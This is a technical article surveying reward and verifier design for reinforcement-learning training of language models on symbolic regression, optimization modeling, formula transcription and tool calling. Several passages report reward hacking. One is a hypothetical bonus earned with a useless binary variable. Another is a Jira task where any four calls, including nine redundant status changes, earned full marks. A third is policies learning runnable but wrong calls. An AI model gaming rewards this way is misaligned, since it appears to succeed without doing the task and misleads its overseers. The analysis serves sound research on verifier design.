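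R², which equals 1 − NMSE, is a looser measure of fit that hides differences in accuracy. Three methods using Qwen3-Coder-480B had average R² values between 0.991 and 0.998, but the share of problems they fitted to within 1% ranged from 11.9% to 49.1%.

A formula with enough terms can pass through any set of points, so limits on length give some protection. Petersen and colleagues allowed at most 30 symbols, and Xia and colleagues allowed ten constants. But x − x³/6 falls within both limits.

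Some researchers also reward equations for having the right form. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) and *SymbolicLM* (2026) both use GRPO with a reward that combines numerical fit with similarity to the true equation's *skeleton*, which is the equation with its constants replaced by placeholders. This reward needs the true equation as a reference answer, which researchers have when they generated the data themselves but a scientist looking for an unknown law does not. When *L2G-SR* (2026) tests formulas, it scores fit and form separately, measuring form by the distance between the formula's tree and the true equation's tree.

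The data points used to compute a reward matter as much as its formula. *Helix* (2026) uses −log₁₀(NMSE), which adds 1 for every tenfold reduction in error and has no upper limit. The paper defines this error on the benchmark's test points. If the policy trains on that reward, its final score on the same points can't show how well its formulas predict new data.

### Optimization models

Companies use *optimization models* to plan deliveries, production and work schedules. A model has decision variables (the quantities to choose), an objective to minimize or maximize, and constraints that every plan must satisfy. A program called a solver finds the best plan. The policy must turn a description in ordinary language into such a model and the code that runs it.

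Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such problems. Their reward is a sum:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The response has the required format | 0.5 |
| The code runs | 1 |
| The optimal value is within 0.01 of the reference value | 2 |
| Second stage of training only: the value is right and the model uses an advanced technique | 1 |

In the first stage, code that runs but gives the wrong value earns 1.5 of a possible 3.5. The last reward is meant to encourage techniques that harder problems need, such as binary variables for yes-or-no decisions. In principle, a policy could also earn it by adding a binary variable that has no effect on the plan.

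The next table gives the trained model's results on five test sets, and shows how much the reference value adds.

| Test set | Code ran and returned a result | Value matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| MAMO Easy | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| MAMO Complex | 97.2% | 62.1% |
| IndustryOR | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| OptMATH | 88.1% | 29.0% |

The two columns are nearly equal on the easy sets. On IndustryOR's 100 problems from industry, 63 of the model's programs ran but returned a wrong value. A verifier that tested only whether the solver returned a result would have rewarded almost three times as many responses as one that checked the results against the reference answers.

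Training still raised the average match rate over the five sets, from 37.6% for the untrained model to 62.1%. Chen and colleagues used a penalty like GRPO's for drifting from a saved policy, but applied it only to the mathematical model and the code, leaving the policy free to change how it reasons. Without any penalty, the share of programs that ran on IndustryOR fell from 96.0% to 87.0%.

### When a missing constraint changes nothing

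A matching value doesn't prove that the model is right. In one problem that Chen and colleagues print, a company must deliver at least 200 large tires in as few trips as possible. A plane carries 10 tires per trip and costs $1,000, and a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The company has $22,000 and can't make more plane trips than truck trips.

The next table shows what happens when a policy makes one mistake in the model.

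| Model | Fewest trips | A plan the solver may return | Matches the reference of 26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26 | 12 planes, 14 trucks ($21,800) | yes |
| Budget omitted | 26 | 13 planes, 13 trucks ($22,100) | yes |
| Fractions of a trip allowed | 25 | 12.5 planes, 12.5 trucks | no |
| Limit on planes omitted | 20 | 20 planes, no trucks | no |

Without the budget constraint, the solver can return a plan that costs $100 more than the company has. The verifier accepts this plan because other 26-trip plans fit the budget, so the optimal value is the same with or without the constraint. Checking the value also doesn't catch errors in how the program presents the result. The paper's sample solution prints the objective, which is the number of trips, as a total cost in dollars.

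The check is useless for some problems. When the question is only whether a workable plan exists, modelers often give the solver a constant objective, such as 0. Every model with a solution then has an optimal value of 0, however many constraints are missing.

Missing constraints account for 37.3% of errors on NL4OPT and 20.0% on MAMO's complex problems, according to *Opt-Verifier* (2026). These counts don't show how many of the omissions left the value unchanged.

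A stronger test is to run both models again with different numbers. If the company has only $21,000, the complete tire model has no solution, while the model without a budget still returns 26 trips. This test needs a complete reference model, because the right answer for a new budget can't be worked out from a stored value of 26.

In *ORGEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried five random sets of numbers for each problem. More than 60% of the models had no possible solution with the random numbers, so there were no values to compare. Among the rest, the verdict on 5.89% of the model pairs changed depending on which numbers were used.

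Their own method instead compares the models' structure. It turns each model into a graph that links every variable to the constraints it appears in, then tests whether the two graphs are the same apart from names and order. The method gave the same verdict for every set of numbers, and it took about half a minute on problems that no solver has yet solved. But it rejects a correct model that expresses the problem differently, for example with extra variables, so it replaces false positives with false negatives. It also needs a complete reference model.

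### Where the reference values come from

Chen and colleagues chose their reference values by vote. A language model answered each problem in ten slightly different expert roles, and a solver ran the answers. Each answer scored points for agreeing with the others on the optimal value, on whether to minimize or maximize, and on the number of binary and whole-number variables. The optimal value from the highest-scoring answer became the reference.

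Voting corrects occasional mistakes but not those that most of the answers share. On IndustryOR, voting raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.0% to 36.0%, so most of the winning values were still wrong. The training problems may have been easier than those in IndustryOR. However, the researchers also discarded problems on which a baseline model matched the reference at least eight times in ten. This filter removes easy problems but keeps any problem where the baseline reliably finds the right value and the reference is wrong.

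For *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) got their values by running the reference programs in an existing dataset of 3,000 problems. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and its average accuracy on five test sets rose from 42.3% to 60.5%. A copy fine-tuned on full worked solutions reached 59.4%.

That comparison probably overstates the gain from reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model averages 56.6% on the same five sets when it reasons before writing code. If that is the fairer starting point, training added about four points.

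The paper's test is also more lenient than its training reward. The reward allows an error of 0.0001, but the test accepts any value within 5% of the reference. In the tire problem, 25 trips would count as correct because it is 3.8% below the reference answer of 26, even though that plan includes half a plane trip. Chen and colleagues allowed a relative error of one in a million, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

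The clearest advantage of rewarding the value appeared when Guan and colleagues switched to a solver that the models had not trained with. On MAMO's easy problems, the fine-tuned model fell from 88.3% to 0% because fine-tuning had taught it the commands of one particular solver. The model trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 88.2% to 84.8%.

Two graduate students also examined 516 of the models by hand, before and after training. The share with a wrong variable, such as one that allowed fractions, fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. The share with a wrong or missing constraint fell only from 18.0% to 16.1%, and errors in the objective hardly changed. This fits the tire example, where allowing fractions changed the value but omitting the budget did not. It doesn't prove that the verifier missed the constraint errors, because omitting the limit on planes also changed the value, and constraint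 errors may be harder for a policy to correct.

### Formulas copied from images

Transcription software turns a picture of a formula into LaTeX. The reference is the LaTeX for the same formula, but comparing the two texts works badly:

| Reference | Transcription | Difference in the text | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `{1 \over 2}` | most of the characters | the same fraction |
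| `x^{10}` | `x^10` | two missing braces | x¹0 instead of x¹⁰ |

A reward based on the number of differing characters would score the second transcription, which is wrong, higher than the first, which is right. Symbolic equality is also the wrong standard, because it would accept 1/2 when the page shows 0.5, which has the same value but a different printed form.

Recent work therefore compares the formulas as they look in print. In *From Pixel to Precision* (CVPR 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this for handwritten formulas. Their program renders the policy's LaTeX and the reference as images, reduces each image to a sequence of columns, and measures how many edits separate the two sequences. With this score as the reward for GRPO, the share of formulas recognized correctly was on average 1.1%, and at most 1.37%, higher than with strong earlier methods. The gain is small, but it appeared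 with several models on three datasets.

A graded score like this gives a formula with one wrong symbol most of the credit. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), which transcribes whole pages, uses pass-or-fail tests instead, because a small difference can matter a lot. For each formula, a test renders the reference and the policy's version with KaTeX, a program that displays LaTeX on web pages, and compares the relative positions of the symbols. Other tests check tables, reading order and whether certain phrases appear. The page's reward is the share of tests it passes, so passing four out of six earns 0.67.

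The researchers showed real pages to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had it write web pages that looked similar, at about 12 cents each, so nobody had to transcribe the training pages by hand. A program then turned each web page into an image for the policy to read and took the tests from the page's source code. If Claude misread a formula on the original page, the training example was still sound, because the image and the tests both used the formula Claude had written. The program built the question from the answer, as in most Countdown puzzles. The final set had 2,186 pages and 30,381 tests.

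The model passed 70.8% of the tests on pages from mathematical research papers after supervised fine-tuning, and the final model passed 83.0%. Much of this gain made up for a loss caused by the newer fine-tuning dataset, since the model had passed 78.6% with an earlier one. The final model's parameters were also an average of six training runs, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the reward.

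The training reward and the benchmark use the same kinds of test, so a policy that learns to pass them will score well on both. The training images were clean pictures of web pages, and the score on old scanned documents rose only from 45.6% to 47.7%.

### What each check takes on trust

Only the data check works without a reference answer. It relies on the measurements being accurate and covering conditions in which competing formulas would give different results.

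A solver can run a model without a reference, but a result shows only that the model has a solution. The verifiers in these studies needed a reference value to check whether the model fits the problem. This check assumes that the reference value is correct and that a model with the same optimum has the same constraints.

Both transcription rewards need reference LaTeX, and neither checks that it matches the image. In principle, a program could instead render the policy's formula and compare the result with the input image, which already contains the answer. This could work for a clean image in a known typeface, but not directly for handwriting, because a correct transcription in print looks different from the handwritten formula.

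## Function calls compared with a reference call

Datasets of function calls usually store a correct call with each request, as the APIGen dataset does, so a verifier can compare the policy's call with the stored one. The verifier can accept or reject the whole call, or give separate credit for the tool, the parameter names and the values. Experiments have produced conflicting results on which method trains a better model.

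Suppose a user asks to book a flight to Oslo on March 3 for two people, and the dataset stores this call:

```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "arguments": {"destination": "Oslo", "date": "2026-03-03", "passengers": 2}}
```

### Exact match

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues) uses an all-or-nothing reward. A response earns 1 if its reasoning and call are inside the required tags and the call matches the reference call in tool name and every argument. Otherwise it earns 0. The verifier parses both calls before comparing them, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. A booking call with the wrong number of passengers earns 0, the same as a call to the wrong tool.

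Researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on nearly 70,000 examples from two datasets, ToolACE and xLAM (published output of the APIGen pipeline). The 7-billion-parameter model's score on single-turn questions from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL) rose from 76.95% to 84.82%.

### Partial credit

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, scored the parts of a call separately. Let $G$ be the set of stored calls, and pair each stored call $G_j$ with one of the policy's calls, $P_j$. Three scores measure how well they agree:

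$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_j \frac{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cap \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cup \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_j \sum_{k \in \mathrm{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

Here $N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the stored calls and the policy's calls, and $\mathrm{keys}$ gives the parameter names in a call. The last line adds 1 for each stored value that the policy reproduced. The highest possible total is

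$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\mathrm{keys}(G_j)|$$

The verifier pairs the calls in whichever way gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$, and rescales it:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

This reward lies between −3 and 3. A format reward of 1 or 0 is added to it, so the full reward is at most 4.

If the policy books the right flight for one passenger, it gets 1 point for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values, for a total of 4 out of 5. The correctness reward is then 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, whereas an exact-match reward would be 0.

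Qian and colleagues sampled four responses to each request. Suppose three of them make the one-passenger mistake and the fourth calls an unrelated tool with unrelated parameters. Under exact match, all four earn 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal. With partial credit, the unrelated call earns −3, which gives it an advantage of −1.73, and the three wrong bookings each get an advantage of +0.58. The policy learns to choose the right tool, but it also becomes more likely to book for one passenger.

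If the fourth response is completely correct instead, both rules give it +1.73 and the others −0.58, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Partial credit therefore changes the update only when it gives the wrong responses different scores.

The formula doesn't use the schema, so the reward can fail to reflect how serious a mistake is. In the earlier weather example, the stored call has `location` set to Palo Alto and `units` set to Celsius. A call for Paris in Celsius scores 3 points out of 4 and gets a reward of 1.5. A call for Palo Alto that leaves out the optional `units` scores 2.5 points and gets a reward of only 0.75, although it's more useful.

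### The right arguments on the wrong tool

If the policy calls `search_flights` with the right destination, date and number of passengers, it doesn't book a ticket. Under the formula as printed, the call still gets 0 points for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values, so it earns the same 1.8 as the booking with one wrong value. The paper's matching rule picks the pairing with the highest total and does not require the paired calls to name the same tool.

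Other descriptions of the reward are stricter. In their NeurIPS conference slides, Qian and colleagues say that the reward checks parameter names "for the chosen tool(s)". Project Lifelong Agents summarizes the reward as comparing values "in matched tool calls". *ToolSample* (2025), which reuses the reward, gives credit for parameter names only if the tool's name is correct. Under this stricter rule, the search would score 0 out of 5 and earn a reward of −3. The software used for training may therefore not have the flaw in the printed formula.

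Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, describe this flaw as credit leaking to the wrong tool and prevent it with a *gate*, a condition that a call must meet before it can earn further credit. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the parameter names also match exactly, and the last 0.3 if every value matches as well. The table leaves out the format rewards.

| Policy's call | Exact match | *ToolRL*, as printed | *ToolRL*, arguments count only on the right tool | *MATCH* |
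|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One wrong value | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Three wrong values | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| `passengers` left out | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| `search_flights` with the right arguments | 0 | 1.8 | −3 | 0 |

The gated reward is also coarser than *ToolRL*'s, since a call with one wrong value earns as much as one with three wrong values. And it doesn't penalize extra calls, so a policy could book the flight once for one passenger and once for two, and still earn the full reward. *ToolRL*'s printed formula doesn't penalize an extra call either when it uses the same tool, because $N_P$ is a set and counts each name once.

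*MATCH* compares the rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on *ToolRL*'s 4,000 examples. It tests each reward twice, once using all the examples in every pass and once selecting examples near the limit of the policy's current ability. The table gives accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use in conversations.

| Reward | All examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60.47 | 64.82 |
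| *ToolRL* | 64.32 | 65.33 |
| *MATCH* | 66.67 | 72.19 |

The gated reward did best in both columns. With selected examples, exact match came within about half a point of *ToolRL*'s reward. This makes sense if exact match is weak mainly because it gives no training signal when every response fails, since selection removes many of the requests where that happens.

The experiment doesn't show that the gate caused the improvement, because the rewards also differ in how they score parameter names and values. Adding only the tool-name condition to *ToolRL*'s printed formula would have been a cleaner test.

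Wrong tools also become rare during training. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO on the same data. The model scored 97.65% on tool names and 95.60% on parameter names, but only 76.91% on values, and 63.38% of its responses were completely correct. By that stage, most errors are wrong values, which the gate against wrong tools doesn't affect.

### Two ablations that disagree

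Qian and colleagues tested their reward against three stricter versions. The first requires tool names and parameter names to match exactly, but still gives credit for each correct value. The second gives credit for a call's parameters only if all the names and values are right. The third requires the whole set of calls to match. The table shows overall BFCL accuracy.

| Model | Original | Exact names | All parameters together | Whole set |
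|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20 | 40.71 | 37.65 | 36.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98 | 52.06 | 51.36 | 51.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10 | 39.82 | 38.62 | 35.95 |

The original reward gave the best result for every model, and the stricter rewards harmed the models in different ways. With the strictest reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on BFCL's synthetic calling questions fell only from 77.96% to 76.44%, but the model lost most of its ability to recognize when none of its tools fit a request. Llama-3.2-3B kept that ability, but its accuracy on the calling questions fell from 74.38% to 52.00%.

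Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Their model scored 84.82% with an exact-match reward. Adding 0.2 for correct format lowered the score to 83.74%, and adding another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. Most of the second drop came from BFCL's *live* questions, which are based on real-world data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to earn the easier rewards without getting the call right.

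These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams tested different kinds of partial credit. Zhang and colleagues never gave credit for individual arguments, where trained models make most of their mistakes. They also used far more data and a larger model, and tested only on requests that needed a call. The larger model probably does not fully explain the difference, since *ToolRL*'s reward also beat exact match in the *MATCH* experiment, which used a model of the same size.

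Differences of one or two points may also be chance. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated *ToolRL*'s training five times with the same data and settings. On live questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 50.63%, compared with 60.73% in *ToolRL*, and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 69.23%, compared with 73.78%. These gaps could come from chance or from a difference in testing. They are larger than any difference in Zhang and colleagues' ablation, and larger than any difference in Qwen2.5-3B's overall scores in *ToolRL*'s ablation.

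### Adding several rewards together

*ToolRL* adds the format and correctness rewards before GRPO computes the advantages. *GDPO* shows how this can lose information. Suppose format and correctness are each worth 0 or 1, and the policy writes two responses. If the first earns neither reward, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the second earns one reward or both.

The paper's method computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them. A response that earns both rewards now gets +2, and one that earns only one gets +1. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch.

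Averaged over five runs with *ToolRL*'s rewards, the method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's BFCL accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81%, and the share of its responses in the correct format from 76.33% to 80.66%. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 39.20% to 40.87%. These accuracy figures are simple averages of three BFCL categories, so they aren't comparable with *ToolRL*'s overall scores.

Computing a separate advantage for each reward also changes how much each reward counts. In *ToolRL*, correctness can vary by 6 points and format by 1. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes this difference and gives format much more influence. Shrinking the correctness range to between −1 and 1 also gives format more influence, but when Qian and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall accuracy fell from 46.20% to 39.47%. The *GDPO* result therefore doesn't show that giving format more weight helps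 in general.

*CorrGRPO* keeps the summed reward but changes the divisor to a quantity based on the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with a large range doesn't dominate. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that were completely correct rose from 63.38% to 67.61%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 71 requests, which would make the difference three requests. On API-Bank, the average rose by about one point.

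Another option is to make one reward conditional on another. *GDPO* tried this on mathematics problems, where a model can easily earn a reward for short answers by giving up accuracy. When *GDPO* counted the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *MATCH* does the reverse, requiring a call to pass the easy check on the tool before it can earn credit for the harder parts.

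### Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

A developer who has stored calls can also use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce each call token by token. This takes much less computation than GRPO, so reinforcement learning has to produce a better model to justify the extra computation.

Qian and colleagues report a large advantage for GRPO over fine-tuning. Trained on the same 4,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.38% on BFCL with GRPO and 36.53% with fine-tuning. But the untrained model scored 41.97%, so fine-tuning made it worse, which suggests that fine-tuning was a poor baseline here. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 44.10% and 44.16%.

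Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and calls for ToolACE requests, kept the 5,518 responses with correct calls, and trained a Qwen2.5 model on these examples in several ways:

| Training | Average BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the calls alone | 81.47 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and calls | 82.71 |
| Fine-tuning on half the examples, then GRPO on the other half | 83.17 |
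| GRPO on half the examples | 83.01 |
| GRPO on all the examples | 83.24 |

GRPO led by only half a point over fine-tuning with reasoning. Its clearer advantage was that it didn't need DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The broadest comparison, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026), favors fine-tuning. It covers six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive. The GRPO reward gave partial credit, weighting format at 0.2, the tool at 0.3 and the arguments at 0.5. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples, fine-tuning was best in 15 of 18 cases and GRPO in two. When they came from a different dataset, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases and fine-tuning in 19, but GRPO's average lead was less than one point. Splitting the data evenly between the two methods was rarely best.

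The quality of the fine-tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Laskar and colleagues trained only LoRA's small set of added parameters. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried updating every parameter:

| Test set | Untrained | LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

Fine-tuning every parameter made the model worse on two of the three datasets, a result similar to that of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in *ToolRL*. Comparing GRPO only with this kind of fine-tuning can make GRPO look better than it is.

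The scoring may also favor fine-tuning. Laskar and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it reproduced all the stored calls, allowing for differences such as capital letters or a number written as text. Fine-tuning teaches a model a dataset's conventions, such as always filling in an optional parameter, and this scoring rewards following them on test questions from the same dataset. This would help explain why the advantage disappears on other datasets.

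GRPO's results on other datasets were also erratic. After training on ToolACE, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved slightly on xLAM, while the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 76.6% to 41.4% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 78.3% to 57.0%. The training data often mattered more than the method. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the three datasets gave an average of 82.5% on xLAM, compared with 64.8% for fine-tuning on Glaive alone.

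### When no call is right

Sometimes the right response is to make no call. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a user asks for a movie ticket in San Jose at 11 p.m. but doesn't name a movie. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model asked for the title and date instead of inventing them. In another, the user asks for the slope of a line perpendicular to y = 3x + 2, but the available tool finds critical points of functions. The model correctly answered −1/3 without calling the tool.

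A verifier can reward answering without a call only if the dataset includes requests that need no call and the reward has a rule for them. Zhang and colleagues' reward gives 0 to any response without a call. *ToolRL*'s format reward follows the stored response, so if that response is a plain answer, the policy must also answer without a call to earn the reward. The correctness formula needs a special case when neither response contains a call, because both sets of tool names are then empty and the first score becomes 0/0. Neither reward checks the text of the answer, so a wrong answer would have earned as much in training as the right one.

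BFCL tests this ability with requests that none of the available tools fit. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show how easily a change to the reward can damage it:

| Training | Correct on synthetic calling questions | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.00 | 82.49 |
| *ToolRL*'s reward | 77.96 | 56.44 |
| Correctness range reduced to −1 to 1 | 78.56 | 16.44 |
| Whole set of calls must match | 76.44 | 12.24 |
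| Extra reward for longer reasoning | 70.58 | 4.52 |

The untrained model's high score in the last column means little, because a model that never calls a tool would score 100%. The three altered rewards had little or moderate effect on the calls themselves, but the policy began calling tools for almost every request. A test with only requests that need a call would miss most of this damage. Larger models did better with *ToolRL*'s reward. On requests that needed no call, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 56.01% to 84.85%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 62.66% to 76.68%.

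Laskar and colleagues count no no-call examples in xLAM, but they make up 56.1% of ToolACE and 73.3% of Glaive. Their reward gives credit for correctly making no call, so a policy trained on Glaive could earn most of the available reward without ever using a tool. Some models did very badly on xLAM after GRPO training on ToolACE. A habit of making no call might explain this, but GRPO training on Glaive, which has even more no-call examples, didn't cause a similar collapse.

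The trained models' accuracy scores are inconclusive. None scored above 48.3% on Glaive's test set. In the training set, 73.3% of requests need no tool call, so a model that never called a tool would be right that often on a test set with the same mix. The test set may have a different mix, or the metric may not give credit for correctly making no call.

### Scoring a sequence of calls

Office tasks often take several calls, so a reward can credit the order of the calls as well as their arguments. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) built five small simulations of Atlassian's Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. The paper describes its rewards as needing no human label during training, but the researchers wrote the expected arguments for each task by hand, so the verifier still relies on reference answers.

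The most complex task requires both a Jira sub-task and a Confluence page. The policy earns 0.10 for each of nine correct arguments. It can earn another 0.45 in total for looking up the existing items first, checking the results afterward and completing both parts. It loses 0.25 for leaving out either part and 0.15 for inventing a tool or creating a duplicate. The credits add up to 1.35, but the verifier caps the reward at 1. The policy could therefore get three arguments wrong and still earn the full reward, as long as it still earned all the other credits.

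The table compares Qwen3.5-4B's average reward with instructions alone and after GRPO training.

| Task | Instructions alone | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Each task had only 6 to 12 prompts, and the researchers tested the policy on the same prompts they trained it on. The results show that GRPO can fit these rewards, but not that the policy learned to handle new requests.

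In the fifth task, moving a Jira ticket to a new status, the reward itself failed. It gave 0.25 for every tool call, up to a total of 1, with no penalty for unnecessary or invented calls, so any four calls earned the maximum. Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.00 before any training, and in one attempt it changed the ticket's status nine times and still got full marks.

The verifier for this task also had a bug. It compared the code for the new status with a whole number, but the schema defines that code as text. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the schema and so missed a bonus that the larger model received. Vissa and colleagues reported both faults but did not fix them, and they excluded the task from their main results.

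## Function calls checked by running them

A verifier that compares calls with a stored set can reject a different set that works just as well. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The policy can filter the restaurants by cuisine and then by rating, or in the opposite order, and get the same list. A verifier that runs the calls can check the resulting list regardless of the order of the filters.

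### What each check needs to know

Running a call is one of several checks, each stricter than the last. The table shows the result of each check on the earlier weather example, where the user asks about Palo Alto but the policy requests the weather in Paris.

| Check | What the program needs | Verdict on the Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | the rules of JSON | passes |
| The call fits the schema | the tool's schema | passes |
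| The call runs without error | a working tool | passes |
| The calls leave the required state | a condition written for this task | nothing to check, because a weather request changes nothing |
| The final answer is right | the expected answer, or a way to compute it | fails, unless the two cities have the same weather |

None of the first three checks uses the user's request, so they would return the same result for the Paris call even if the user had asked about Paris. They therefore need no label, but they also can't show that the call is correct.

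Running a call can catch errors that a schema check misses. A schema can require a hotel ID to be a string, but checking that the hotel exists means calling the booking service.

The last two checks need a standard for each task, and that standard goes out of date when the data is live. For example, a stored temperature for Palo Alto can be wrong an hour later. Most training environments therefore use tools that return fixed data.

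### What APIGen's filter rejected

Liu and colleagues asked four language models for about 40,000 entries each and published how many each stage of the APIGen filter rejected. These counts show how often a call can run and still be wrong. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the share of calls that ran but failed the final stage, where another language model judged them.

| Model that wrote the entries | Bad format | Failed to run | Rejected by the judge | Kept | Working calls rejected |
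|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 31.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6.0% |

The two label-free stages made most of the rejections for the weaker models. But the judge then rejected about a third of the two weakest models' working calls, which those stages alone would have let through. The judge is not a program with a fixed rule, and its verdicts can be mistaken. Some of its rejections are also due to impossible questions rather than bad calls. The execution stage makes mistakes too, because it counts a timeout as a failure even when the call is right.

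When Liu and colleagues put the discarded entries back into the training data, the models did worse on BFCL, and the smaller model's score fell more. The filter was therefore removing harmful data, although the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the checks were never used as a reward.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, saw a similar gap during reinforcement learning. In one of their runs, the reward depended only on calling the right tools in the right order. About 90% of the policy's calls ran, but only about 52% matched the reference call. (Elsewhere the paper describes execution success as collapsing in the same run, so the first figure may be too high.)

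### A reward built on execution

Kulkarni and colleagues turned the ladder of checks into a reward for GRPO. The policy writes a whole sequence of calls, in which a later call can use the result of an earlier one, and the verifier awards up to ten points:

| Component | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the sequence parses | 1 |
| Schema | tool names exist, parameters match, types match | 3 |
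| Execution | every call runs | 1 |
| Answer | the final output equals the expected answer | 5 |

The verifier deducts a quarter of a point for each mismatched parameter or type. A call with an invented tool name gets none of the three schema points, because the verifier has no schema to check it against. The verifier divides the total by ten. In the Paris weather example, a valid call that runs but gives the wrong answer scores 0.5, half the maximum.

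The reward weights the answer so heavily because smaller weights led to reward hacking, where the policy learned to write valid calls that ran but stopped improving before it learned to answer correctly. GRPO's arithmetic can produce this result. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, three run but give a wrong answer, and four fit the schema but fail to run.

| Response | Advantage if the answer is worth 5 | Advantage if the answer is worth 1 |
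|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.57 | +1.98 |
| Runs, wrong answer | −0.07 | +0.54 |
| Fails to run | −0.59 | −0.90 |

Wrong answers that run become more probable with the smaller weight and slightly less probable with the larger one, but the decrease happens only because the group contains a correct response. If four responses run with wrong answers and the other four fail to run, the four that run get +1 under either weighting.

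### DepthBench

To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a benchmark with 163 simulated tools and 1,710 questions. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of calls that a question needs. Finding the weather at the destination of the user's next flight has a depth of at least 2, because the policy must look up the flight first. A question has depth 0 if no available tool can answer it.

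Qwen3-8B was trained on 944 of the questions and tested on the other 766, which used different tools. One comparison run used *ToolRL*'s reward for matching a stored call, and another rewarded only the format and the final answer.

| Depth | Format and answer only | Matching stored calls | *TIER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.04 | 92.16 | 98.04 |
| 1 | 94.38 | 90.00 | 99.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 14.74 | 97.89 |
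| 3 | 3.33 | 17.33 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 24.44 | 93.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| **Overall** | **66.15** | **67.49** | **98.57** |

The overall scores hide most of the difference, because about 63% of the test questions need only one call. Judging by the percentages, there were only ten questions at each of the two greatest depths, so a score of 90% there means nine correct answers. The evidence from depths 2 to 4, with about 215 questions, is much stronger.

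The outcome-only reward failed because the untrained model, without examples in its prompt, solved none of the questions at depth 2 or beyond. Nearly every group would therefore have contained eight wrong answers and no signal about which was better. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same untrained model solved 72% at depth 2 and 50% at depth 6, so an outcome-only run that started from that level might have done far better.

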